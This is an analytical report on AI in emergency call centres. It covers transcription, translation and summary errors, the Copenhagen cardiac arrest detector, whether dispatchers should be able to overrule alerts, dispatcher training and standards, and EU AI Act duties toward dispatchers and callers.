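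Automatic transcripts are especially likely to get short answers wrong. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. If the dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing and the caller answers "uh-uh", losing that answer barely changes the transcript's word error rate.

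Recognizers can also add words that nobody said. In *Robocalls* (2026), "thank" was by far the most common word in transcripts of recordings with little speech, probably because the recognizer Whisper tends to insert "thank you" there. Emergency calls can have long silences too, for instance when a caller puts the phone down to look at the patient. Gizikis and Lonergan report that the Czech pilot's transcripts included sentences that were not part of the conversation, particularly when people spoke fast. Testers in Czechia and the Basque Country also found passages in the wrong order, which can make a "yes" appear to answer a different question.

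### How one word can change the response

Nobody appears to have published a comparable error rate for machine translation of emergency calls or texts. The only evidence from the European pilots is testers' impressions of a handful of test calls in Andalusia and about 70 in Czechia. The Czech testers rated translation from Portuguese into English highly but translation from English into Portuguese poorly. A dispatcher using such software could receive good English without knowing that the caller was hearing garbled instructions. In Andalusia, testers found the translations too literal and said that background noise caused delays that made fluid conversation impossible.

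Czech speakers can ask a question by intonation alone, and the software in the Czech pilot also could not recognize when they did. "Dýchá" means "he is breathing" if the voice falls and "is he breathing?" if it rises, so misreading that one word could be dangerous.

Suppose a Czech tourist calls about a man who has collapsed and doesn't respond. She asks her husband, who is bending over the man, "Dýchá?" ("Is he breathing?"). The husband shakes his head, but the dispatcher's screen shows her question translated as a statement, "He is breathing."

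The dispatcher now believes the man is unconscious but breathing, and so may tell the tourist to turn him on his side instead of starting chest compressions, and may send an ambulance without a doctor. The man's chance of survival falls by roughly 10% a minute, so if the mistake goes unnoticed for two minutes, he loses about a fifth of it. A cardiac arrest detector working from the same text might raise no alert, and the summary for the ambulance crew would list the patient as breathing. The dispatcher would see three consistent outputs, all based on the same mistranslated word.

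### Invented details in summaries

A summary can be wrong even if the transcript is completely accurate. Wrenn and colleagues had GPT-4o, now an old model, summarize 31 of the doctors' calls. Trainee doctors compared the summaries with the recordings and scored them 4.6 out of 5 on average. But 7 of the 31 summaries included times that nobody had stated, and 2 put events in the wrong order. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready.

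The researchers' instructions may have encouraged some of this, because they told the model to give the number of minutes since the chest pain started, whether or not anyone had mentioned it. A dispatch summary with fixed fields could lead software to fill gaps in the same way. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking only for times that the speakers explicitly discussed. They also point out that some of the "invented" content was sound inference, such as describing a patient as stable from the vital signs.

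*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an analysis by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from a test of AI-written clinical notes. It found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If inventions occurred independently at that rate per sentence, a ten-sentence summary would have a 14% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853¹⁰) and a 6% chance of containing one that could affect diagnosis or treatment. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found both kinds of error in summaries of 100 hospital visits, though the average error had a low potential for harm.

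Omissions in a summary may be harder to catch than invented details. An ambulance crew might question a strange statement, but nothing on the screen would prompt them to ask about an allergy the software had left out.

### What different checks can catch

Court and colleagues want both sides to see the translation and confirm that the software has detected the right language, because someone texting 911 is more likely to know some English than the dispatcher is to know the other language. The idea is plausible but untested in emergencies, and it would help people who know no English the least. Software could translate the English back into their language, but this can hide the original error. In the example above, "He is breathing" would be translated back into Czech as "Dýchá", the word the caller had used.

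Confirming the language is simpler. After the early problems in Ludwigshafen, the supplier let dispatchers lock the language once the software had identified it, and the centre welcomed the change.

On a voice call, where the caller has no text to look at, the dispatcher can read back the facts that would change the response, such as the address and whether the patient is breathing. But the caller's confirmation passes through the same software, so a consistent error can go unnoticed. A better test is to ask in a different form. For example, the dispatcher could ask the caller to say "now" every time the patient takes a breath, a reply that needs almost no translation.

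Ludwigshafen's dispatchers also asked for ready-made messages for phrases they used constantly, and the supplier added them. A human translator can check these messages in advance, unlike sentences the software produces during a call. The pilot did not measure how many misunderstandings this prevented.

A human interpreter can notice that an answer makes no sense and ask what the caller meant, but getting one in time is difficult. 911Translate (2026), which offers a competing AI service, puts the wait at 2 to 10 minutes. In *Perceptions of Prehospital Care for Patients With Limited English Proficiency*, American ambulance workers called telephone interpreting inefficient and used it as a last resort. One complained of long lags and had little confidence in some interpreters. A British call-handling supervisor said in Nunes Vieira's survey that it was hard even to let a 999 caller know that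 an interpreter was about to join.

Some callers never get an interpreter. *Navigating Emergency Care After Injury* describes refugees in England and Wales who faced complex triage questions in English, often without one. The Ohio centre used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%, although 6.4% of residents over the age of five speak English less than "very well". Many of these residents may manage in English or have someone else call, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show how many needed an interpreter and didn't get one.

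The realistic alternative to machine translation is therefore sometimes a long wait, which can be deadly. *I'm sorry, my English not very good* (2021) cites international studies that link language barriers on emergency calls to later recognition of cardiac arrest, less resuscitation by bystanders and lower survival. If the chance of survival without compressions falls by 10% each minute, a patient loses 19% of that chance during a 2-minute wait and 65% during a 10-minute one. Even if a translation got the key fact wrong one time in ten and every such error were fatal, using it would do less harm on average than waiting two minutes. The same error rate could be unacceptable for a patient in a stable condition, who loses little by waiting.

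Court and colleagues object that people too often compare machine translation with no help at all, when they should compare it with a qualified interpreter. A centre can meet part of this objection by using both. New Orleans already uses software only until an interpreter joins, and Convey911's *ConveyConnect Launches AI Interpreter Built for 911 and Emergency Communications* (2026) advertises a one-touch switch to a human. The company says that human interpreters remain the default for high-stakes calls, but a dispatcher who starts with the AI has to judge from its translation whether the call is high-stakes. Requesting an interpreter at the start of every translated call would avoid this problem, though some calls would turn out not to need one.

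The recording is the best check on a summary because it doesn't depend on the software. Wrenn and colleagues suggest including quotations from the transcript so that doctors can confirm critical details. A quotation would show that a doctor had only considered giving a drug, but it would repeat any word the recognizer got wrong. Linking each line of the summary to the audio would solve that and looks technically feasible, since the best recognizer in *EgoEMS* timed the start and end of each word to within 0.18 seconds on average. An ambulance crew could then play the few seconds of audio behind the word "breathing". Whether crews would do so on the way to a patient is unknown, and the links would not help them find omissions.

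A centre can estimate its error rate by reviewing a sample of calls afterwards. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, describes software that reviews calls for accuracy and critical information. If that software works from the same transcript, it will miss the transcript's errors, so someone who speaks the caller's language has to listen to the recording. Reviewers also need clear rules for what counts as an error. In the study by Wrenn and colleagues, two raters gave a summary the same score only 62% of the time.

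The sample must also be fairly large. If 2% of translated calls contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. With 150 calls, the chance falls to 5%. A centre would need that many in each language, since accurate translations from Spanish are no evidence that those from Nepali are accurate. For less common languages, it might have to review every call.

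## Whether a dispatcher may overrule the system, and who answers for it

Dispatchers may disagree with an alert because they have heard the same call, but they can hardly overrule a mistranslation that reads like good English. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could ignore alerts. Zicari and colleagues asked whether they should have had that choice, and set out an argument that allowing it leads to deaths.

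### How the assessors worked

Zicari and colleagues used Z-Inspection, a procedure that applies ethics guidelines an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The organisers check for conflicts of interest and recruit people from several professions, who work through scenarios of the system in use and describe any problems in their own words. They then file each problem under the guidelines' four principles and seven requirements, which include human oversight and accountability. The last steps are to verify claims about the system and make recommendations.

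About 30 people assessed the Copenhagen detector, including specialists in medicine, law, ethics and computer science. Four groups worked separately, so that no single view could sway everyone, then merged their results into ten ethical issues and nine conflicts between values. The first issue was that nobody had made clear whether the AI should advise dispatchers or control their decisions.

The method is good at finding questions, but the 2021 paper answers few of them because it stops before the verification step. The model remained a black box to the team because they kept the software company out to avoid a conflict of interest. The paper describes interviews with the project's leaders but none with dispatchers, which is a serious gap when the question is how much dispatchers should decide. It also contradicts itself about their part in the design, since dispatchers attend workshops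 on the alert in one passage but have no involvement in designing the system in another.

### The argument for binding alerts

Zicari and colleagues raise the argument as a conflict between human control and saving lives, without endorsing it. It runs as follows:

1. The detector recognizes a larger share of cardiac arrests than dispatchers do.
2. A missed arrest harms the patient equally whether the dispatcher dismissed a true alert or dropped a correct suspicion because no alert appeared.
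3. Dispatchers who may ignore alerts will ignore some true ones.
4. More patients will therefore die than if dispatchers had to obey every alert.

The first premise is true on average. Zicari and colleagues use a 10% advantage as an example, and the gap in the trial was 7.5 percentage points. But the size of the gap does not determine how many patients a binding rule would help. Suppose dispatchers recognize 80 of 100 cardiac arrests and must then obey a detector's alerts. A detector that flags 90, including those 80, would add 10 recognized arrests. One that flags only 60 would add 20 if its 60 included all the arrests dispatchers had missed. The benefit depends on how many true alerts dispatchers would otherwise dismiss, and in Copenhagen they dismissed few.

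The detector's average record is also a poor guide to how often it is right when a dispatcher disagrees with it. By the earlier estimate, only about 3.4% of the calls on which obeying the alert would have changed the response involved a cardiac arrest. The average also doesn't show that the detector worked badly for some callers, such as those with a heavy dialect. Binding alerts would not harm these callers directly, since a dispatcher could still act without an alert. But dispatchers who get used to obeying alerts might also start to treat the lack of one as a sign that there is no arrest, and the detector is most likely to miss a real arrest when one of these callers reports it.

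The second premise is right about the patient, but it compares only two ways of missing an arrest and leaves out false alerts, which draw ambulances away from other people. As calculated earlier, if dispatchers in the trial had always obeyed the system, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses to false alerts. If recognition raised each of the 54 patients' chances of survival by five percentage points, the rule would have saved about 2.7 lives. It would have saved lives on balance unless the extra responses caused more than about one death per 560 responses. The five points are only an illustration, and nobody has measured how many deaths the extra responses would cause.

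The third premise is also true, but a dispatcher who overrules an alert may have information that the software lacks. The Copenhagen model did not use background sound. If a caller says that a man has collapsed and isn't responding, and the dispatcher then hears the man swearing at the caller in the background, a binding rule would still require the dispatcher to send a doctor. The dispatcher might also remember an earlier call about the same incident, or understand a caller whose English the software has transcribed as meaningless Danish.

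A rule requiring a full response to every alert could change the detector's accuracy. Dispatchers' own questions can help trigger an alert, so the rule would give them a reason to avoid certain wording. The trial's error rates come from calls handled by dispatchers who had no such reason.

The case for requiring dispatchers to follow the AI is stronger in the Swedish task of ranking waiting patients, where a wrong choice didn't require an extra ambulance and dispatchers would probably have done better by always following the model. The case is too weak to justify a binding rule for cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen. Zicari and colleagues would consider removing the dispatcher's discretion only if the AI were highly accurate, and they count an incorrect AI overruling a correct dispatcher among the biggest risks.

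### Requiring a second question

A centre could instead require dispatchers to check every alert but leave the conclusion to them. When an alert appears, the dispatcher asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher treats the call as a cardiac arrest. If the patient is awake and talking, the dispatcher dismisses the alert. The rule also needs a default for callers who can't tell, and it should not apply once the dispatcher has started coaching compressions.

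Checking the alerts takes little time. The detector flagged about 90 calls per dispatcher during the 16-month trial, and checking them all at 20 seconds each would take a dispatcher half an hour. In a real arrest, a 20-second delay reduces the patient's chance of survival by about 3%, but dispatchers in the trial took that long to recognize the arrest after an alert anyway.

However, a caller who was wrong the first time may be wrong again. Someone who mistakes a dying patient's gasps for breathing will probably answer "yes" twice, so the second question should take a different form, such as the breath-by-breath check suggested above for translated calls.

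The Copenhagen trial may already have tested this compromise, but published accounts of its protocol differ. If dispatchers repeated the two questions, its result is the best evidence on the compromise, and it shows no significant gain. If they often skipped the questions, the compromise remains untested.

### Where the blame falls

A dispatcher who may overrule an alert has to answer for the choice. The four possible outcomes expose the dispatcher to very different amounts of criticism:

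| | Patient in cardiac arrest | Patient not in cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher acts on the alert | Correct response | Needless ambulance and doctor, perhaps while another patient waits |
| Dispatcher overrules the alert | Missed arrest, with a record of the alert | Correct decision that nobody is likely to notice |

A detector may add a time-stamped alert to the record of a missed cardiac arrest, which would otherwise be only a recording of a confusing conversation. A reviewer knows afterwards that the alert was true, but to the dispatcher it looked the same as the four or five false alerts that appear for every true one. A fair reviewer would have to judge the decision by what the dispatcher could hear and see at the time.

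Zicari and colleagues write that the dispatcher is "always ultimately liable", but elsewhere they treat liability as an open question that depends on national law. Whatever the law is, it is unfair to blame people for a decision unless they could have decided otherwise and had some way of knowing better. Copenhagen's dispatchers were free to dismiss an alert, but their main way of testing one was to question the caller again. It would be reasonable to criticise a dispatcher who dismissed an alert without asking further questions, but much less so if the dispatcher had asked and got a wrong answer.

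People other than the dispatcher also made choices that affect whether a cardiac arrest is missed. The project team set the balance between missed arrests and false alerts, the company trained the software only on Danish speech, and the head of the emergency service allowed it into routine use. Zicari and colleagues expect that an injured person would struggle to prove what each of them contributed, partly because the company keeps the model's details secret. The dispatcher's part is much easier to prove because it is on the recording.

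Suppliers also emphasise the human decision. Intrado (2026), a US company that makes 911 technology, holds that no AI system has the authority to dispatch help or close an incident "without explicit human authorization". This rules out a system that sends ambulances by itself, but not an alert that the dispatcher must follow. The dispatcher would still authorize the response, but that authorization means little if they aren't allowed to refuse.

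Fear of blame could lead dispatchers to obey the system even without a formal rule. Zicari and colleagues doubt that dispatchers will go against the system, because accepting an alert can be easier than rejecting it. The trial team, however, complained that dispatchers did not comply. Both could be right at different times, since a single inquiry into an ignored alert might quickly change how a whole centre behaves.

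### Written reasons for overruling

Zicari and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may ignore an alert if they can give a good reason, which requires them to know how the model makes mistakes. The researchers offer no evidence that having to justify a decision improves it. A reason written soon after the call, before anyone knows the outcome, would record what the caller said and so could protect the dispatcher from being judged in hindsight. Reasons collected over many calls could also reveal faults in the detector. For example, if dispatchers often write "patient snoring", the developers would know to investigate how the detector handles snoring.

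If dispatchers must give reasons only when they overrule the system, following it becomes the easier choice. Of 90 alerts, about 74 would be false, and a dispatcher who correctly dismissed all of those would have to justify each dismissal, but would never have to justify following an alert. After a few weeks, many of the reasons would probably be a stock phrase.

A better record would cover every alert, whether or not the dispatcher followed it, and take one tap to complete after the call. The options could include "patient awake", "already recognized" and "did not see the alert". The last would help answer a question that the Copenhagen trial left open, but dispatchers will choose it only if they won't be punished for it. The records mainly protect the institution if nobody opens them until a patient has died, but they help dispatchers and patients if managers read them every month and correct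 the detector or the training.

### Whether dispatchers would lose their skills

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Zicari and colleagues fear that good advice from a machine makes people pay less attention, so that their skill and sense of responsibility decline. Each dispatcher handles so few cardiac arrests that they have little practice to lose. Deskilling could also make the detector work less well, because it depends on the answers to the dispatcher's questions. If a dispatcher waits for an alert before asking about breathing, the detector may never get the information it needs to issue one.

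There is no direct evidence yet that the alerts deskill dispatchers. In the trial, dispatchers still recognized most flagged cardiac arrests when the alert was hidden, so there was no sign of deskilling. But the trial also protected against it, because about half of the alerts were hidden at random and dispatchers could not safely wait for one. That protection ended when the detector went into routine use.

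A centre could use its own server outages to check for deskilling. If dispatchers recognize fewer cardiac arrests during outages in the third year than in the first, they may have come to depend on the software. The centre wouldn't have to switch the software off for the test, but outages would need to be frequent enough to include a useful number of arrests.

The software could also make dispatchers better at their work. Zicari and colleagues imagine dispatchers using it to learn which signs in a conversation matter. For that, dispatchers would need to know why it raised an alert and what happened to the patients, and Copenhagen's dispatchers were told neither.

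### What a dispatcher is owed

If a centre holds dispatchers responsible for their decisions about alerts, it should give them the information they need to make those decisions well. Most of it belongs in training or a briefing before the shift, because dispatchers can't study error rates during a call. The screen then needs to show only what has changed or what to do next.

| What the dispatcher needs to know | When | What Copenhagen's dispatchers received |
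|---|---|---|
| How often the system is wrong, and what this means for an alert | Before the shift | Training on the system and the trial; the accounts mention no error rates |
| Which callers and situations it handles badly | Before the shift, with a notice during such calls | No notice on the screen |
| Whether it is running and can follow the conversation | During the call | No indication |
| What an alert requires | Before the shift, with a reminder in the alert | Instructions, though published accounts of them differ |
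| What the system records, and who may use it | Before the shift | A consent form for the trial |
| What was wrong with the patient | After the call | No structured feedback from ambulance crews |

Error rates are easier to use as counts than as percentages. In a briefing, Copenhagen dispatchers could have been told that of 20 cardiac arrests, the detector flags 17 and misses 3, and that of 50 alerts, about 9 are true. They could also have been told that when a dispatcher is inclined to send a lesser response despite an alert, about 1 call in 29 is an arrest. That last figure is the most relevant to the decision to overrule, but it became available only after the trial.

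The team knew beforehand that in the 2014 recordings, 20.9% of the model's cardiac arrest alerts were true, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Telling dispatchers both numbers would have prepared them for many false alerts and reminded them that their own suspicions were usually wrong too.

The dispatchers got four one-hour staff meetings and the pilot month. At the trial's rate, each dispatcher would have received five or six alerts that month, about one of them correct. That is enough for dispatchers to learn what an alert looks like, but too few for them to learn when to doubt one.

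Dispatchers also need to know who will see the records. Zicari and colleagues learned that the Copenhagen team had chosen not to compare individual dispatchers, partly to avoid putting their cooperation at risk. Other centres are moving towards closer review. In Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026), city officials describe CommsCoach, software that checks recordings of every call, where trainers used to pick calls at random. Its checks include whether operators asked questions in the right order. Such software could easily check whether a dispatcher asked again after an alert, but the recording alone would not show whether the patient had been in cardiac arrest.

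Software that reviews how calls were handled also makes mistakes. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, tested one such system on 1,244 real calls in Nashville and found that it agreed with experts in 94.3% to 95.9% of assessments. If the software marks a dispatcher down, the dispatcher should therefore be able to have a person listen to the call. Sometimes the recording will show that the software was right. One Nashville trainee reported a system error after getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and never confirmed it.

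The same duties apply to other tools. In Carey's survey, emergency communications staff wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as translation. Dispatchers can overrule a translation only if they have another way to understand the caller, so they need to know which languages and scripts the software handles and how to get an interpreter.

### Training and professional standards

Many agencies provide much less than this. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,975 people in policing, prisons, emergency communications, fire and ambulance services. Half of the agencies had no AI policy, and 66% had given their staff no formal AI training. PowerDMS sells policy and training software, so it gains from publicising such gaps. The figures also do not separate dispatch centres from other agencies.

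Training time is a large part of the problem. According to Chen and Ma, training one new call-taker takes up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction, while many US centres lack more than a quarter of the staff they need. Their system reduces the burden by having an AI play the caller. In six months, 190 people in Nashville completed 1,120 practice sessions with it and received a report immediately after each one.

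These sessions teach call-taking rather than how to judge an AI's advice, but a centre could adapt them by adding alerts to the practice calls and telling the trainee straight away whether each alert was right. Fifty practice alerts would provide as much experience with alerts as about nine months of work in Copenhagen. Only about nine of the 50 should be right, because trainees who saw mostly correct alerts would learn to trust them far more than they should on real calls.

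In October 2025 the main US professional body, the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO), approved a new version of its quality assurance standard, with more guidance on AI and automation. A week later it approved the first update in ten years to its minimum training standard for dispatchers. APCO said the update reflected the need to work with advanced technologies.

That same month APCO began work on a standard specifically for AI, *Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence Integration into the Emergency Communications Center*. The announced topics include training, cybersecurity, ethical and legal considerations, and mental health support for dispatchers. The list does not include error rates, dispatchers' power to overrule the system or feedback on outcomes, though the broader topics could cover them. The working group was to meet twice a month for 50 minutes,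 which would add up to about 12 and a half hours of meetings by the end of June 2026.

APCO has probably published the standard, although its own publications conflict on this. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the standard among those APCO approved and published that year. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, an APCO web page with news as recent as September 2026, still describes it as something the working group will produce. But the annual report is more explicit, and the web page's description may be out of date.

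APCO also has ties to the companies that such a standard would affect. APCO and iCERT, an industry council, started a programme for responsible AI partly out of concern that the technology's known risks might hold back its adoption. In June 2026, APCO agreed to add its call-taking protocols to a product from GovWorx, which makes Milwaukee's CommsCoach. Suppliers know their products well and can help write a workable standard, but they would bear much of the cost if it required them to give every centre the error rates for its own callers. APCO's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires centres to follow them.

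## What the law requires dispatchers and callers to be told

APCO's standards are voluntary, but European law requires some of the same things. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, divides most of its duties between the "provider" of a system, usually the company that sells it, and the "deployer", here the emergency centre that uses it. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed most of the rules that would require dispatchers to be told about their software's limits, but callers must already be told when a machine answers the phone.

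### Which systems are high-risk

The Act's strictest rules, short of outright bans, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of the uses that qualify, including AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities among dispatches (point 5(d), artificialintelligenceact.eu).

An AI system's classification depends on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement, according to a summary of the European Commission's draft guidance in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). A system is therefore not exempt just because a dispatcher makes the final decision.

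The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe an assistant that transcribes an emergency call, compares it with past calls and checks it for signs of a life-threatening emergency. The Commission considers this assistant, which closely resembles the Copenhagen detector, high-risk. It also considers software that searches a queue for urgent calls high-risk, even if a person decides which to answer first.

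Software that transcribes a difficult call and picks out keywords is not high-risk under point 5(d), because it does not evaluate or classify the call. It would become high-risk if the words "not breathing" triggered an alert instead of just being highlighted in the transcript, although a dispatcher might react to both in the same way. A supplier could not avoid the rules by selling transcription and alerts as separate products that work together. According to Mondaq, the Commission would assess them as one system if their joint output materially influenced a decision about a person.

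Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare information for a human assessment. The Commission's example is software that shows a commander each casualty's location and body temperature without ranking the casualties. A cardiac arrest detector is unlikely to qualify because it assesses the emergency itself.

These examples could still change. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 June, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026). The final version will not be binding, but regulators will probably use it as a benchmark.

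### What a centre and its dispatchers must know

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give the emergency call centre instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups, which in Copenhagen could have included callers with a heavy dialect.

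The article doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. A supplier could report a sensitivity and specificity as high as Copenhagen's without mentioning that most alerts were false. The supplier might not know what share of alerts will be true for a new customer, because this varies between centres. But the instructions must also help the centre interpret the output, so there is a good argument that they should explain how to calculate this share.

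The instructions go to the centre, and Article 13 does not require the centre to pass the figures on to each dispatcher. Article 26(2) requires the centre to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret or disregard its output, and stay aware of automation bias.

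The blank screen in Copenhagen would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because dispatchers could not tell whether it meant a low probability or a server failure. A rule that they must obey every alert would also be hard to reconcile with the power to disregard the output. Oversight of individual alerts would mean little unless dispatchers had it, because a shift supervisor could hardly review an alert in the seconds available. This would weaken any argument by a centre that it had assigned oversight to a supervisor instead.

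Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which those workers will be subject. It is unclear whether this covers dispatchers who only receive alerts. The case for including them is stronger if the system also analyzes what they say, as Copenhagen's did. The requirement applies more clearly to software that scores how dispatchers handle calls, because point 4(b) of Annex III separately lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use.

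Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from their voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A centre could therefore use software to detect panic in a caller's voice, but Article 50(3) would require it to tell the caller, unless the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime. The centre could use software to detect stress in a dispatcher's voice only for medical or safety reasons.

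Article 4 already places a general duty on suppliers and centres to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the setting in which staff use the system. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, so it no longer requires anyone to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Article 4 does not mention error rates.

### What callers and patients must be told

Three provisions of the AI Act give people outside the centre a right to information. Under Article 50(1), the supplier of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts.

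If a centre uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, Article 26(11) requires the centre to tell those people that it is using the system.

The third provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives people a right to an explanation if the centre based a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and the decision significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The centre must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

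The table shows how these provisions would apply to three kinds of system once all the rules are in effect.

| | Detector that only alerts the dispatcher | Translator between caller and dispatcher | AI that answers the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of talking to AI (Article 50(1)) | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Notice of high-risk use (Article 26(11)) | Yes | Probably not, unless it also assesses calls | Yes, if it assesses how urgent calls are |
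| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Yes, if the decision was based on its output | Probably not, unless it also assesses calls | Yes, if it assesses urgency and the decision was based on that |

### A detector that only alerts the dispatcher

A detector that only listens to the call does not converse with the caller, so Article 50(1) does not apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude this kind of decision-support software. But the detector helps the dispatcher decide what to send, so Article 26(11) should apply.

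Article 26(11) sets no deadline or wording for the notice. The Act's preamble adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Reading all this aloud would delay help, so a centre would probably use a public notice. It is unclear whether a web page would count as informing callers who have never visited it. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could settle this.

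The right to an explanation may be weakest when a dispatcher misses a cardiac arrest. If the dispatcher overruled a correct alert, the centre could argue that the decision was not based on the system's output because it went against it. If no alert appeared, the centre could argue that there was no output. A patient could reply that the dispatcher took the lack of an alert as a sign that there was no cardiac arrest, but this would be hard to prove.

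Article 86 also doesn't clearly require the centre to explain why the software produced an alert. The centre might comply by describing when the alert appeared, what the dispatcher asked next and why the dispatcher sent the response they did, even if nobody could explain how the detector reached its result.

### A translator between caller and dispatcher

The Commission lists automated translation tools among the systems outside Article 50(1). The caller is talking to the dispatcher through the software, much as they would through an interpreter. It is less certain that a tool falls outside the article if it also acts on its own, for example by asking the caller to repeat an address, because it would then be responding to the caller directly.

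The draft guidance on high-risk systems gives no example of translation software for emergency calls. Its reasoning about transcription suggests that translation software would also fall outside point 5(d) unless it assessed the calls too. If so, the supplier would have no duty under Article 13 to give the centre error rates for each language, and the centre would have no duty under Article 26(11) to tell the caller about the software.

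This is a weakness in the Act, because dispatchers find a translation harder to check than an alert, and a mistranslation can be as dangerous as a mistaken alert.

Article 50(2) also requires suppliers to mark AI-generated text and audio in a way that other software can detect, a duty that matters more for records than for the call itself. The Commission exempts ordinary translations and transcripts but not summaries, because summarizing changes the content. The mark need not be visible, so an ambulance crew could receive a properly marked summary without knowing that AI wrote it.

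### An AI that answers the phone

An AI voice on an emergency or non-emergency line clearly falls under Article 50(1). The Commission's examples include AI hotlines for reporting incidents and police phone lines for general inquiries. The exception for law enforcement does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes.

The notice can be short. The European Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start of the call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone is not enough, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant" or a notice in the terms and conditions. The system must also say that it is an AI if the caller asks or seems confused. Reminders may be necessary in longer or riskier conversations, particularly with distressed or vulnerable people.

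The duty does not apply if it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI, but an emergency line could hardly use this exception. The Commission requires that there be almost no doubt, and it does not accept the exception for systems open to a public that includes children and others who may find it harder to recognize AI. The duty would therefore still apply even if the AI's voice sounded robotic.

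Article 50(1) requires the provider to build this notice into the system. A centre that develops its own AI voice and uses it under its own name becomes the provider and takes on that duty. If the AI also assesses how urgent calls are, the centre will also have to inform people under Article 26(11). The Commission allows both notices to be given in a single message.

The AI voice also counts as generated audio under Article 50(2). The Commission may allow an exception for live audio that nobody records, but emergency centres normally record their calls.

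### When the caller is not the patient

Suppose a woman finds an unconscious stranger in the street and calls 112. The detector analyzes her words, but the dispatcher's decision mainly concerns the stranger. The Act does not define who is "subject to" a high-risk system in this situation. It defines "subject" only for people who take part in real-world tests.

The wording of Article 26(11) suggests that the patient should be informed, since the notice is for people about whom the system helps to make decisions. Arguably, the caller should be too, because point 5(d) covers the evaluation of emergency calls and the dispatcher's decision could lead to the caller being asked to perform chest compressions. Informing both would be safest.

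A public notice or a message during the call could inform the woman, but telling her would not inform the man, because she is not his representative and may never see him again. The ambulance service or hospital could tell him later, perhaps in his treatment paperwork. Article 26(11) does not rule this out, but by then he could no longer make any choice about the call.

The man could request an explanation under Article 86 if he survived and the other conditions were met. If he died, his family might not have that right, because the article gives it to the affected person and does not mention relatives. They might have to file a complaint, go to court or use national rules on medical records to find out what part the software had played.

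### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the Act's timetable.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, weakened from 27 July 2026 |
| Notice of talking to AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
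| Notice of emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions, oversight and notices about high-risk systems (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, or 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but probably without practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |

The amendments did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules in Article 6 that classify systems as high-risk. A caller who requested an explanation today could argue that Article 86 is in force, and the centre could reply that no system yet meets its conditions. The centre's argument seems stronger, though it makes little sense to have a right that nobody can use.

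Lawmakers justified the delay by citing late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements for enforcement. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on suppliers' quality management, was ready by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a high-risk model is already on the market when the rules start, its supplier and users need not comply until its design changes significantly. Other centres can buy the same model later without triggering the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A public emergency centre could therefore use an unchanged cardiac arrest detector until then without giving callers notice under Article 26(11).

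The grace period probably does not suspend Article 50(1) for an older AI voice that assesses urgency, although its wording is broad enough for a supplier to argue that it does. The preamble to the amendments presents the grace period as relief from the high-risk rules, and the Commission treats the duty to identify an AI voice as separate from those rules.

### Data protection law

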